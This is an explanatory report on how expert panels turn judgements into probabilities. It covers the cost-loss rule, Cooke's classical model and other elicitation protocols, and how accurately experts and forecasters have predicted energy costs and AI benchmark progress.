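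The Antarctic science scan also directly influenced research plans, rather than precautions. Scientists submitted about 1,000 research questions, and 75 representatives reduced them to 80 at a workshop. A follow-up project then brought in 60 experts to work out what technology, transport and money the research would need. National Antarctic programmes have since used the results to set goals, judge past spending and guide new investment. The people who would fund and support the research took part in the follow-up, which probably made them more likely to use the results. Few of the questions were warnings in the ordinary sense, and the funders would presumably have paid for some of the same work without a scan.

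The conservation panel's warning about unregulated fishing in the central Arctic Ocean probably did not cause the international ban that followed in 2021. The five countries bordering the Arctic Ocean had already signed a declaration against such fishing in July 2015, months before the panel published its list for 2016. The scan may have drawn more attention to the issue, but negotiations were already under way.

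All three cases count as successes if the only test is whether action followed. A stricter test would include the Australian case, perhaps the Antarctic one, but not the Arctic one.

### When a doubtful warning deserves action

A low action rate is only a problem if people are ignoring warnings that deserve a response. A simple rule, known as the cost-loss rule, can help to identify them. Let *C* be the cost of a precaution, *L* the loss it would prevent if the danger came about, and *p* the probability of the danger. The precaution has an expected benefit of *pL*, so it is worthwhile when *pL* > *C*, or

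*p* > *C* / *L*

*L* is only the part of the loss that the precaution would prevent. If a disaster would cost £50 million and the precaution would prevent £20 million of that, *L* is £20 million. If the precaution costs £1 million, it is worth taking whenever the probability of the disaster is above 1/20, or 5%.

A warning that is usually wrong can easily pass this test. Imagine a centre that screens 117 possible hazards about as accurately as Britain's health scanners screened new technologies. It flags 35 hazards, of which five come about, and leaves 82 unflagged, of which two come about. With the same costs as before, the results are:

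| Policy | Cost of precautions | Loss avoided | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Act on the 35 warnings | £35 million | £100 million | £65 million |
| Act on all 117 hazards | £117 million | £140 million | £23 million |

Acting on every warning gives the best result, although six out of seven are false alarms. A flagged hazard has a 14% chance of occurring, well above the 5% threshold, while an unflagged one has only about a 2% chance.

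The best decision depends on how much each precaution costs. At £4 million, the threshold rises to 20% and it is better to ignore even the flagged hazards. At £200,000, the threshold falls to 1% and it is worth protecting against all 117. The centre's warnings therefore improve the decision only when the threshold is between about 2% and 14%. This also supports Ansoff's advice to begin with cheap steps, since a low cost can justify acting on a weak signal.

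Organisers can apply the rule without an exact probability by calculating the threshold first and asking the experts whether the chance is above or below it. This works well when the threshold is 5%, but less well for catastrophes. If a £1 million precaution could prevent a £10 billion loss, the threshold is 0.01%, and few experts can tell whether the chance of an unprecedented event is above or below that. The rule could then seem to justify a precaution against almost any disaster someone can imagine. Governments with limited budgets would still have to compare the precautions and choose those that prevent the most expected harm per pound.

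It can also be hard to estimate how much of the loss is avoidable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), gives this as one reason why decision-makers underuse forecasts. Officials who learn only that an event has a 20% chance of happening do not know whether a particular policy would change that chance. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking forecasters what would happen under different policies. They also point out that defence planners prepare for serious contingencies without first agreeing on how likely those contingencies are.

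In *Recasting the Warning-Response Problem*, Meyer, de Franco and colleagues criticise judgements about inaction that rely on hindsight and neglect the drawbacks of prevention. Money spent on one danger is unavailable for others, a precaution can create a new risk, and people may behave more recklessly if they expect to be rescued. A decision about whether to act on a warning should include these drawbacks, either as a higher cost of acting or as a smaller avoidable loss.

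The simple rule also treats each warning separately, but repeated false alarms may make people less willing to respond to later warnings. Suppose the centre could publish a shorter list of ten warnings, three of which come true, and officials would act on 90% of them. Using the original costs, the expected net gain is 0.9 × (£60 million − £10 million), or £45 million. The longer list of 35 warnings would produce a net gain of £65 million if officials acted on all of them, but only £26 million if they had grown sceptical and acted on 40%. The longer list is better only if they act on more than about 69%.

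This is a good argument for being selective, but its strength depends on how quickly officials lose trust, which may vary with how much time or money each false alarm wastes. They may not mind reading a two-page note about something that never happens, but they will remember an expensive programme that proved unnecessary. Organisers can also publish a probability with each warning. Officials who know that a warning has a 14% chance of coming true should expect most such warnings to be false alarms, so they have less reason to stop listening when they are.

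## How are expert opinions turned into probabilities, and does testing the experts help?

The cost-loss rule requires a probability, and a new technology rarely has enough past cases to calculate one. Organisers therefore ask experts, often for a range of values from which an analyst can work out the probability.

### From a question to a probability

The organisers first write a question that everyone will read in the same way. In a food-safety elicitation for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, experts had to estimate how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef, taken from 1,193 establishments in 2016, had tested positive for salmonella. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, recommend describing an experiment or measurement that would settle the question, even if nobody could carry it out in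 practice. "Is contaminated beef a serious problem?" fails this test, because two experts could agree on all the facts and still answer differently.

Each expert then privately gives three numbers, the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. Suppose one answers 50, 250 and 900. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the true number is below 50, an even chance that it is below 250, and a 5% chance that it is above 900. Her 90% range runs from 50 to 900.

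An analyst turns these three numbers into a full probability distribution. The simplest way is to spread the probability evenly within each interval. The expert put a 45% probability on the interval between 250 and 900, and about 62% of that interval lies above 500. She also put 5% above 900, so her probability that more than 500 samples tested positive is 0.62 × 45% + 5%, or about 33%. The analyst can calculate the probability for any other threshold in the same way.

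In many elicitations, the experts then discuss the anonymous answers and revise their own in private, much as in a Delphi exercise, before the organisers combine the results. When the question is whether a one-off event will happen, each expert gives a single probability instead of percentiles.

### Three protocols

*The PHEM-B toolbox*, a guide for people who build economic models of public health, lists Delphi, Cooke's protocol and the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) among the leading procedures (*The PHEM-B toolbox of methods for incorporating the influences on Behaviour*). The IDEA protocol, which the 2020 bioengineering scan used for scoring issues, can also produce probabilities. Cooke's protocol, IDEA and SHELF differ mainly in the last step:

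| | Cooke's classical model | IDEA | SHELF |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Discussion** | Optional, before the experts estimate | Between two private estimates | After the private estimates |
| **Seed questions** | Essential | Optional | Not needed |
| **Final answer** | An average that favours experts who did well on the seed questions | Usually an equal average | One distribution that the group negotiates |

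In a SHELF workshop, the experts compare their separate distributions, explain why they differ, and settle on one that the group can accept, even if they don't all believe it. The facilitator usually asks what an impartial observer would conclude after hearing the discussion. Discussion lets the group discount a poor argument, which no formula can do, but it brings back the pressure to conform that Delphi's designers wanted to avoid.

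Experts using IDEA discuss the question but don't negotiate a shared answer. Kemp and colleagues cite early studies in which it performed well against prediction markets. According to *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, groups using IDEA have accurately predicted which research findings other scientists could replicate. Questions about replication resemble one another and have answers within a few years, so they are easier to learn from than questions about a new technology.

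Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, say that structured protocols have spread slowly because few worked examples show how to apply them with little time and money.

### Averaging ranges or averaging probabilities

Even with equal weights, organisers can average experts' judgements in two ways, by percentile or by probability. Suppose one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the percentiles gives a range of 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either expert's own range and contains nothing that either considered likely. Averaging the probabilities leaves half the probability near each expert's range, so the combined distribution correctly shows that the answer could be very low or very high.

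Cooke and colleagues call averaging percentiles a common and rather severe mistake. In the beef question, the average of 48 experts' medians was 533, but the true number was 200. Averaging the experts' whole distributions and then taking the median gave a number close to 200. Across 570 questions, the typical error from averaging medians was 46% larger than the error from averaging the distributions with equal weights.

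*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports a test of averaging experts' percentile estimates in 33 elicitations. In 18 of them, the resulting ranges missed the true values so badly that a well-calibrated forecaster would have had less than a 5% chance of doing as poorly.

IDEA nevertheless recommends averaging percentiles. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA (Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate)*, written for researchers running trials on rare diseases, describes the evidence as mixed and defends the method as simple and easy to interpret. It also supplies code for pooling distributions, which removes much of the practical reason for averaging percentiles instead.

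### How the classical model scores experts

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the classical model in the 1980s. It treats each expert as a hypothesis that data can test. The organisers mix the questions they care about with seed questions from the same field, whose answers they already know or will soon learn. They give more weight to experts who did well on the seed questions. *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016) sets out the calculation.

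Each expert's three percentiles divide the possible answers to a seed question into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, the true answers should fall into the bins in these proportions:

*p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)

The analyst counts how many true answers actually fell into each bin and divides by the number of seed questions, *N*, to get the observed proportions *s*. The gap between the two sets of proportions is

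2*N* · Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

where the sum runs over the four bins and an empty bin adds nothing. For a well-calibrated expert with many questions, this statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, a standard curve that statisticians use to judge whether counts differ from expectation by more than luck. The calibration score is the probability, according to that curve, of a gap at least as large as the expert's. In other words, it is the chance that a well-calibrated expert would do at least as badly.

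Here are five invented experts who each answered 20 seed questions:

| Expert | Below 5th | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | Statistic | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Slightly overconfident | 2 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 4.0 | 0.27 |
| Too cautious | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 4.2 | 0.24 |
| Usually guesses too low | 1 | 4 | 14 | 1 | 5.9 | 0.12 |
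| Very overconfident | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 30.0 | 0.0000014 |

For the last expert, the observed proportions are 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. The sum is 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05) + 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.45), or 0.751, and multiplying by 40 gives 30.0. Twelve of the 20 true answers fell outside this expert's 90% ranges, when only two should have.

Gross overconfidence lowers the score severely, but smaller faults lower it much less, especially when there are few questions. With ten seed questions, an expert whose 90% ranges miss four answers, two above the range and two below, can still score 0.10. A high score therefore means only that the answers gave little reason to doubt the expert's calibration.

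An expert could also score well by giving very wide ranges most of the time, so the model includes an information score, which rewards narrow ones. For each question, the analyst finds the smallest interval that contains every expert's percentiles and the true answer, if known, and usually extends it by 10% at each end. If *r* is the share of this interval that falls in each of an expert's bins, the information score is

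Σ *p* ln(*p*/*r*)

in the simplest version, which treats all parts of the interval alike. Suppose the interval runs from 0 to 100. An expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 gets 0.55, and one who answers 40, 50 and 60 gets 1.15. Halving the width of the 90% range has roughly doubled the score. The analyst averages this score over the questions.

### From scores to weights

An expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the information score, provided that the calibration score reaches a cut-off. Below the cut-off the weight is zero. Suppose three of the invented experts had these average information scores:

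| Expert | Calibration | Information | Product | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: well calibrated | 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 64% |
| B: slightly overconfident | 0.27 | 1.15 | 0.31 | 36% |
| C: very overconfident | 0.0000014 | 2.00 | 0.0000028 | Under 0.001% |

If A, B and C give probabilities of 10%, 40% and 90% that a project will exceed its budget, the weighted answer is 0.64 × 10% + 0.36 × 40%, or about 21%. Equal weights would give 47%. C has the highest information score because C's ranges are narrow, but this hardly affects the result, since calibration scores can vary by a factor of a million and information scores vary much less.

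The cut-off discourages experts from misreporting their beliefs. According to the theory behind the weights, honesty gives the best long-run score only if there is a cut-off. The theory does not specify the level, so the analyst tries different levels and keeps the one that makes the combined answer score best on the seed questions. In this example, any cut-off between 0.27 and 1 would leave only A.

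In 12 of the 33 elicitations that Colson and Cooke studied, the most common version of the model gave the same result as the best expert alone. One of these, on earthquake and volcano hazards for a nuclear waste site in Japan, had 21 experts. Cooke argues that the other experts are not rejected, because a smaller group already captures what they know. That may be hard to explain to the other 20 experts in the Japanese study, or to a minister who thinks the advice came from a panel.

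A variation called item weighting weights experts on each question by their information score for that question instead of their average score. Experts can then reduce their own influence on a question they know little about by giving a wide range.

### Testing the weights on new questions

One reason to test experts is that many of them do badly. Colson and Cooke, in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, found that fewer than a third of the experts in the 33 elicitations were statistically accurate. In a later set of 49 elicitations with 530 experts, Cooke and colleagues found that about three-quarters scored below 0.05 for statistical accuracy. With ten seed questions, an expert gets a score that low when roughly half of their 90% ranges miss the true answer.

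But testing weights on the same questions used to set them favours the weights. Ideally, researchers would test them on the questions the panel was set up to address, but the answers to those seldom arrive, so they use cross-validation instead. They calculate the weights from some of the seed questions, then test the combined answer on the rest. With ten seed questions, for example, they can set the weights with eight and test on the other two, repeat this for all 45 ways of choosing the eight, and average the results.

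The largest tests compare the weighted answer with an equal average of the same experts' distributions. They use the combined score, which is calibration multiplied by information:

| Study | Elicitations | Weighted answer ahead | Average ratio of weighted to equal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eggstaff and colleagues | 62 | 45 (73%) | 2.25 |
| Colson and Cooke | 33 | 26 (79%) | 1.44 |
| Cooke and colleagues | 49 | 42 (86%) | 1.63 |

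The first row comes from *The effect of the number of seed variables on the performance* (Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani, 2014), which tested every possible division of the seed questions. The other two studies used 80% of the questions to set the weights. When Colson and Cooke also averaged over all divisions, the weighted answer did better in 23 of their 33 elicitations and the ratio fell to 1.32.

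The three rows overlap, because the 49 elicitations include the 33, and the 62 include some of the same ones. Eggstaff and colleagues had also divided a few large elicitations into several parts. After removing the duplicates and the divided cases, Colson and Cooke counted 73 separate elicitations. The weighted answer was ahead in 54 of them, which is too many to attribute to chance.

The size of the benefit is harder to judge. In the 49 elicitations, weighted answers were somewhat less well calibrated on new questions than equally weighted ones, with an average calibration score of 0.43 against 0.54. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average about 0.5. The weighted answers scored better overall because their ranges were much narrower. In Colson and Cooke's sample, the weighted answers had about double the information score of equally weighted ones when at least half the seed questions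 were used to set the weights.

Whether a narrower range is worth a small loss of calibration depends on the decision. An engineer choosing between two designs may find a wide range useless and accept the loss. An official who fears a rare disaster may prefer the wider range, because the extreme outcomes that weighting plays down could be the ones that matter. The combined score assumes one particular balance between calibration and narrowness, and the model uses the same balance to set its weights.

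The results also varied a lot between panels. In a study of errors by flight crews, the weighted answer scored 7.5 times as high as the equal average. In a study of the effectiveness of surgery, it scored less than half as high. Colson and Cooke found that the number of experts and seed questions had little to do with the result, while the calibration of the best expert mattered most.

The weights can depend heavily on which seed questions the organisers choose. A 2018 elicitation about melting ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights using each of the 560 possible sets of 13 questions. Eight experts received weight in at least one set, and seven of them received no weight in some sets and all of it in others. Cross-validation therefore supports the general method more than the particular weights in any one study.

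Weighting makes less difference to best estimates than to ranges. Using the seed questions from the 49 elicitations, Cooke and colleagues found that averaging the experts' medians gave a typical error 65% larger than the weighted model's and 46% larger than that from pooling distributions equally. The error from equal pooling was therefore only about 13% larger than the weighted model's. Even that difference may be too favourable to weighting, because the same questions both set the weights and measured the errors. Eggstaff and colleagues used separate questions and found the weighted median closer to the truth in 74% of 75 million comparisons. Those comparisons reuse the same few thousand answers, so they provide much less evidence than 75 million independent comparisons would.

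### Clemen's criticism

Robert Clemen, a decision analyst at Duke University, raised two objections in *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008), before most of these tests existed. He asked whether the model gives experts a reason to be honest about each question, and how well it performs on questions that were not used to set the weights.

He tested its performance by removing one seed question at a time, recalculating the weights from the others, and using them to predict the missing answer. The weighted answer beat equal weights in 9 of 14 elicitations, which could easily be luck. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng then applied the same kind of test to more elicitations and found a significant advantage for weighting among 28, but not when they expanded the sample to 40.

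Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, replied that removing one question at a time is unfair to the weighted answer. Removing a question raises the weight of experts who did badly on it and lowers the weight of those who did well, so each test tends to rely too much on experts who are wrong about the question being predicted. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with a coin that has landed heads five times and tails five times. One expert says the chance of heads is 80% and the other says 20%. They have done equally well, so they get equal weights and the combined forecast is 50%. If one tail is removed, the first expert looks four times as good as the second, and the combined forecast for heads rises to 68%. The removed tail, which the model now has to predict, is therefore given a probability of only 32%. Removing a head causes the opposite error, so the forecast is worse whichever toss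 is removed.

Cooke proposed dividing the seed questions in half and using each half to predict the other. He did this for 13 elicitations with at least 16 seed questions each, and the weighted answer won 20 of the 26 comparisons. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable would occur about one time in 200. Cooke gives a probability of 0.0012, but that is the chance of winning 21 or more. Each panel supplied two of the comparisons, so they are not fully independent.

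This reply and the later, larger tests largely answer the objection about performance. Cooke invented the model and co-wrote two of the three large studies, but the data are public and the testing code came from Eggstaff. Colson and Cooke also found errors in that code and large discrepancies in Lin and Cheng's figures. Another test by people with no stake in the model would be worthwhile.

The objection about honesty is harder to dismiss. The Brier score gives an expert a reason to be honest on every question, but the classical model scores a whole set of answers together, so it rewards honesty only in the long run. In a set of 20 questions, an expert who thought that all the true answers so far probably lay inside their ranges could improve their expected calibration by deliberately giving a bad range for the next question.

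In defence, Cooke argues that scoring questions one by one can reward poor calibration. He imagines two forecasters who each give the probability of rain for 1,000 days, using each of ten probabilities (5%, 15% and so on up to 95%) on 100 days. For the first forecaster, the share of rainy days at each probability exactly matches the forecast. For the second, it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains when it is above. The second is badly calibrated but has the better Brier score, 0.08 against 0.17.

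Many people would still prefer the second forecaster, who tells them correctly every day whether to take an umbrella. Anyone who knew that forecaster's record could also correct the probabilities. The classical model mainly tests calibration, not this ability to distinguish events that will happen from those that won't.

### Seed questions and unprecedented events

The weights are useful only if experts who do well on the seed questions also do well on the questions that matter. An expert might do well on the seed questions through luck, or because those questions happened to suit them.

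To test whether the differences between experts were just luck, Cooke and colleagues made 1,000 scrambled versions of each of their 49 panels. Each expert in a scrambled panel was given one real expert's answer to the first question, another's answer to the second, and so on. If the differences were only noise, a real panel's average calibration score should exceed those of 95% of its scrambled versions in about two or three of the 49 cases, but it did so in 20. The researchers estimate that noise could still explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

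So some experts really are better than others at answering a set of similar questions on the same occasion. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that this advantage might not extend to the target questions if it came from something specific to the seed questions.

The subject of the seed questions matters. In an experiment published in 1988, Cooke, Max Mendel and Wim Thijs found that experts' results on general-knowledge questions did not predict their results in their own field. Experienced and inexperienced people did about equally well outside their field, but the experienced ones did much better within it. A general-knowledge quiz would therefore be a poor way to choose experts on a new technology.

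Seed questions about known facts in the relevant field test whether experts give ranges of a suitable width. This skill probably carries over to new subjects to some extent, since someone whose ranges are far too narrow for last year's data is unlikely to widen them enough when forecasting the next 20 years. But the questions do not test whether an expert understands how a new technology will develop. For example, an engineer may know exactly how much existing batteries cost but be wrong about which kind will replace them.

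Organisers can narrow the gap by choosing seed questions about the near future, such as next year's sales or the result of an unfinished trial. The classical model allows this because it only requires the answers to become known eventually. Such questions test forecasting as well as knowledge, though over a much shorter period than most risk assessments cover. The success of superforecasters, whom researchers picked for their record on questions about current events, suggests that forecasting skill can persist, but it doesn't show how far ahead they can forecast.

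Experts' probabilities are also hard to test when the events are rare. Suppose an expert gives a 1% probability to each of 20 independent disasters, but the true chance of each is 3%. There is a 54% chance that none of them happens, which would make the expert's estimates look reasonable. If the true chance were 1%, the chance of that result would be 82%. Organisers can therefore hardly tell a 1% risk from a 3% risk with 20 questions. They would need hundreds of comparable events, and there are none for an unprecedented catastrophe.

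### Expert forecasts against cost trends

Energy technologies provide a rare chance to check experts' elicited ranges against later results and against forecasts from simple statistical models. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested both kinds of forecast against actual costs in 2019.

The models extend past trends by assuming that cost falls by a fixed percentage either each year (Moore's law) or each time the total amount ever produced or installed doubles (Wright's law). For example, if cost falls by 20% per doubling and the total grows eightfold, or three doublings, cost drops to 0.8³, or 51% of its starting level. The further past costs departed from the trend, the wider the forecast range should be.

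The models' 90% ranges were much more likely than the experts' to contain the actual 2019 cost, and the models' medians were closer to it for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary by one of the research centres involved. Both methods were too pessimistic, with medians above the actual cost for five of the six technologies. For 2030, the experts' ranges were again generally narrower than the models', even though the experts' earlier ranges had so often missed the actual cost.

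This test is small, covering at most ten years and six related technologies, all of which could have benefited from the same policies or advances in manufacturing. Some of the experts' ranges contained the 2019 cost, and the researchers warn against concluding that models are generally better. The test also compares the models with ordinary elicitations, so it doesn't show how well the experts would have done if organisers had weighted them by their answers to seed questions.

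However, the errors fit a wider pattern. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) cites reviews of past forecasts in which experts were often inaccurate and seriously overconfident. *Clean technology cost projections* reports that many cost projections for solar power and batteries are still too pessimistic.

Two surveys of wind-power experts show how quickly a panel's view can become out of date. Wind costs fell much further between 2015 and 2020 than the panel surveyed in 2015 had predicted. In a second survey in 2020, described in *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, experts expected costs to fall by 37–49% by 2050, to 51–63% of their 2020 level. That is about half what the first panel had forecast for 2050, which implies that the first panel expected costs in that year to be about 102–126% of their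 2020 level. Costs had therefore fallen in five years roughly as far as the first panel expected them to fall in 35.

The new forecast for 2050 could also be wrong, and it may partly reflect the recent fall in costs. But the first panel's error was already clear after five years. An organisation that relied on the 2015 survey could have avoided much of the damage by checking the forecasts every year and repeating the survey as soon as costs left the predicted range.

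Models also have weaknesses. They need a record of past costs, which a technology still in the laboratory doesn't have, and they depend on choices that the data may not settle. *The structure of technological learning* examines equipment that makes hydrogen by splitting water. Its forecasts differed considerably depending on whether experience with one design or in one region was assumed to lower costs elsewhere, even with the same rate of learning.

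A more promising approach for new technologies is to ask experts about something they can judge well and use a model to make the forecast. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes one such method, published by Sievert and colleagues in 2024, in which experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation needs customising. Researchers then look up how quickly costs have fallen for older technologies with similar ratings. When Sievert and colleagues applied the method to onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%.

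They made that check after the costs were known, and on only three technologies, so the method still needs to be tested on forecasts made in advance. It also needs data on many older technologies for comparison. Energy researchers have such data for costs, but there is no similar collection for most of the harms a new technology might cause.

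## How well have panels forecast AI capabilities?

Most panels have underestimated how quickly AI systems would improve. The record covers only a few years, but it is unusually easy to check because many forecasts concern scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for testing AI systems.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The first large test began in June 2022, about five months before the release of ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts to estimate the risks to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Over four months, participants made forecasts, explained them to one another and revised them. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy, but neither group changed the other's views much, as Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential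 risk*. The experts remained more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI.

The tournament had 172 questions, of which 38 had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Four of these concerned AI's results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The benchmarks were MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). AI systems did much better on all four than most participants had expected. A summary of the results, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probability that each group had put on what happened:

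| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

As an illustration, these probabilities can be turned into Brier scores. All four outcomes happened, so each forecast scores (1 − *p*)². The superforecasters' score on MATH is (1 − 0.093)², or 0.82. Their average over the four is also about 0.82, and the experts' is about 0.58. Forecasting 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

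That comparison is slightly unfair to both groups. On the three benchmarks, the event being forecast was presumably a score at least as high as the actual score, so the threshold depended on the result. A well-calibrated forecaster's probability for such an event is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, which gives an average Brier score of about 0.33. Both groups still scored considerably worse.

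Each of the experts' four benchmark errors was unremarkable on its own, since events with a 25% probability happen a quarter of the time. It is more telling that all four were in the same direction, but the same advances in language models raised all these results, so the errors are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

The participants were not pessimistic about all technology. Both groups expected green technology to progress faster than it did:

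| Result in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, in tonnes | 320,000 | 600,000 | 10,000 |

The specialists in both AI and climate technology expected more progress than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Their advantage on the AI questions may therefore reflect general optimism about progress in one's own field rather than a better understanding of where AI was heading.

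Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical participant was no more accurate than a simple forecast that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The medians may have been slightly better than the no-change forecast, but there was no evidence that they beat the trend forecast.

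The simple methods did well partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Their success therefore doesn't prove that extending a trend works for AI, where scores can change a lot in a year.

The organisers had also hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views on long-run risks deserve more trust, but it had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of those risks. Accurate and inaccurate participants held similar views, so giving more weight to the accurate ones, as Cooke's classical model does, would hardly have changed the panel's answer. This does not show that forecasting skill is useless over long periods.

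### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of the year. It received 421 responses, mostly from people who followed it on X or read its newsletter. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the results.

The survey included five benchmarks. RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine-learning problems, and a score of 1 means matching human experts. SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI can fix real software problems, and Cybench uses professional cybersecurity competitions. OSWorld consists of simple tasks on a computer, and FrontierMath consists of extremely hard mathematics problems.

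| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Actual | Share of the actual rise that the median predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |

The median forecasts were almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, and fairly close on SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld. They were 20 points too low on Cybench. Some respondents seem not to have extended Cybench's existing trend. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores, because evidence that a model was good at hacking would attract scrutiny.

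The last column shows that some errors were larger than they seem. The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was seven points too high, but the score rose by only nine. On OSWorld, respondents predicted about three-quarters of the improvement. Epoch AI first reported the final OSWorld score as 66.3%, which made the forecast look more accurate, and later corrected it to 72.6%.

The respondents were less accurate about events outside the benchmarks. They expected the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the true figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

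Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of an increase for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for biological, chemical and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score of these medians is about 0.26, roughly the score for answering 50% each time. A question about persuasion never resolved because OpenAI stopped rating that risk.

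Several differences could explain why the benchmark forecasts were better than those in the 2022 tournament. The benchmark respondents had chosen to take part and mostly followed AI closely. Nearly three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, though usually five years or less. They also expected fast progress, and half thought machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

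These forecasters also had an easier task. They were forecasting one year ahead, while the tournament's participants were forecasting two or three. They could see recent scores on the same benchmarks, and many knew that OpenAI's new o3 model had just raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%.

A short horizon can't fully explain the survey's accuracy, because other panels have made large errors over a similar period. Belief in fast progress was not enough either, since respondents who expected machines to match humans by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. Close attention to recent results may have mattered more than general optimism, but the survey can't separate their effects.

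### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since the summer of 2025. The panel regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. Its organisers can repeat a question to see whether the same people have changed their minds.

In late 2025, LEAP asked experts to forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Within a few weeks of the survey closing, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

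That result is less dramatic than it sounds. A reader pointed out in a comment that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five. Four earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones, so GPT-5.2 added two to that total. With so few problems, luck can change the score considerably. Still, the median forecast of 14%, or about two problems, was much too low.

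In spring 2026, LEAP asked about time horizons. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a range of software tasks and works out the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate. A time horizon of three hours at 80% success means the system succeeds about four times in five on tasks that take a skilled person three hours.

The best system had a horizon of 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5, and the median member of the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

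The experts expected a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months, which means doubling about every seven months. But almost all of the growth they expected by December had happened by May.

The superforecasters were not always the most cautious group. They expected AI to reach an eight-hour horizon by 2028, two years before the experts' median. They also gave the earliest median date for AI to beat a benchmark set by superforecasters, 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that AI systems had probably matched skilled human forecasters on that benchmark by July 2026. Matching them is easier than beating them, so these forecasts have not yet failed, but the later dates look doubtful.

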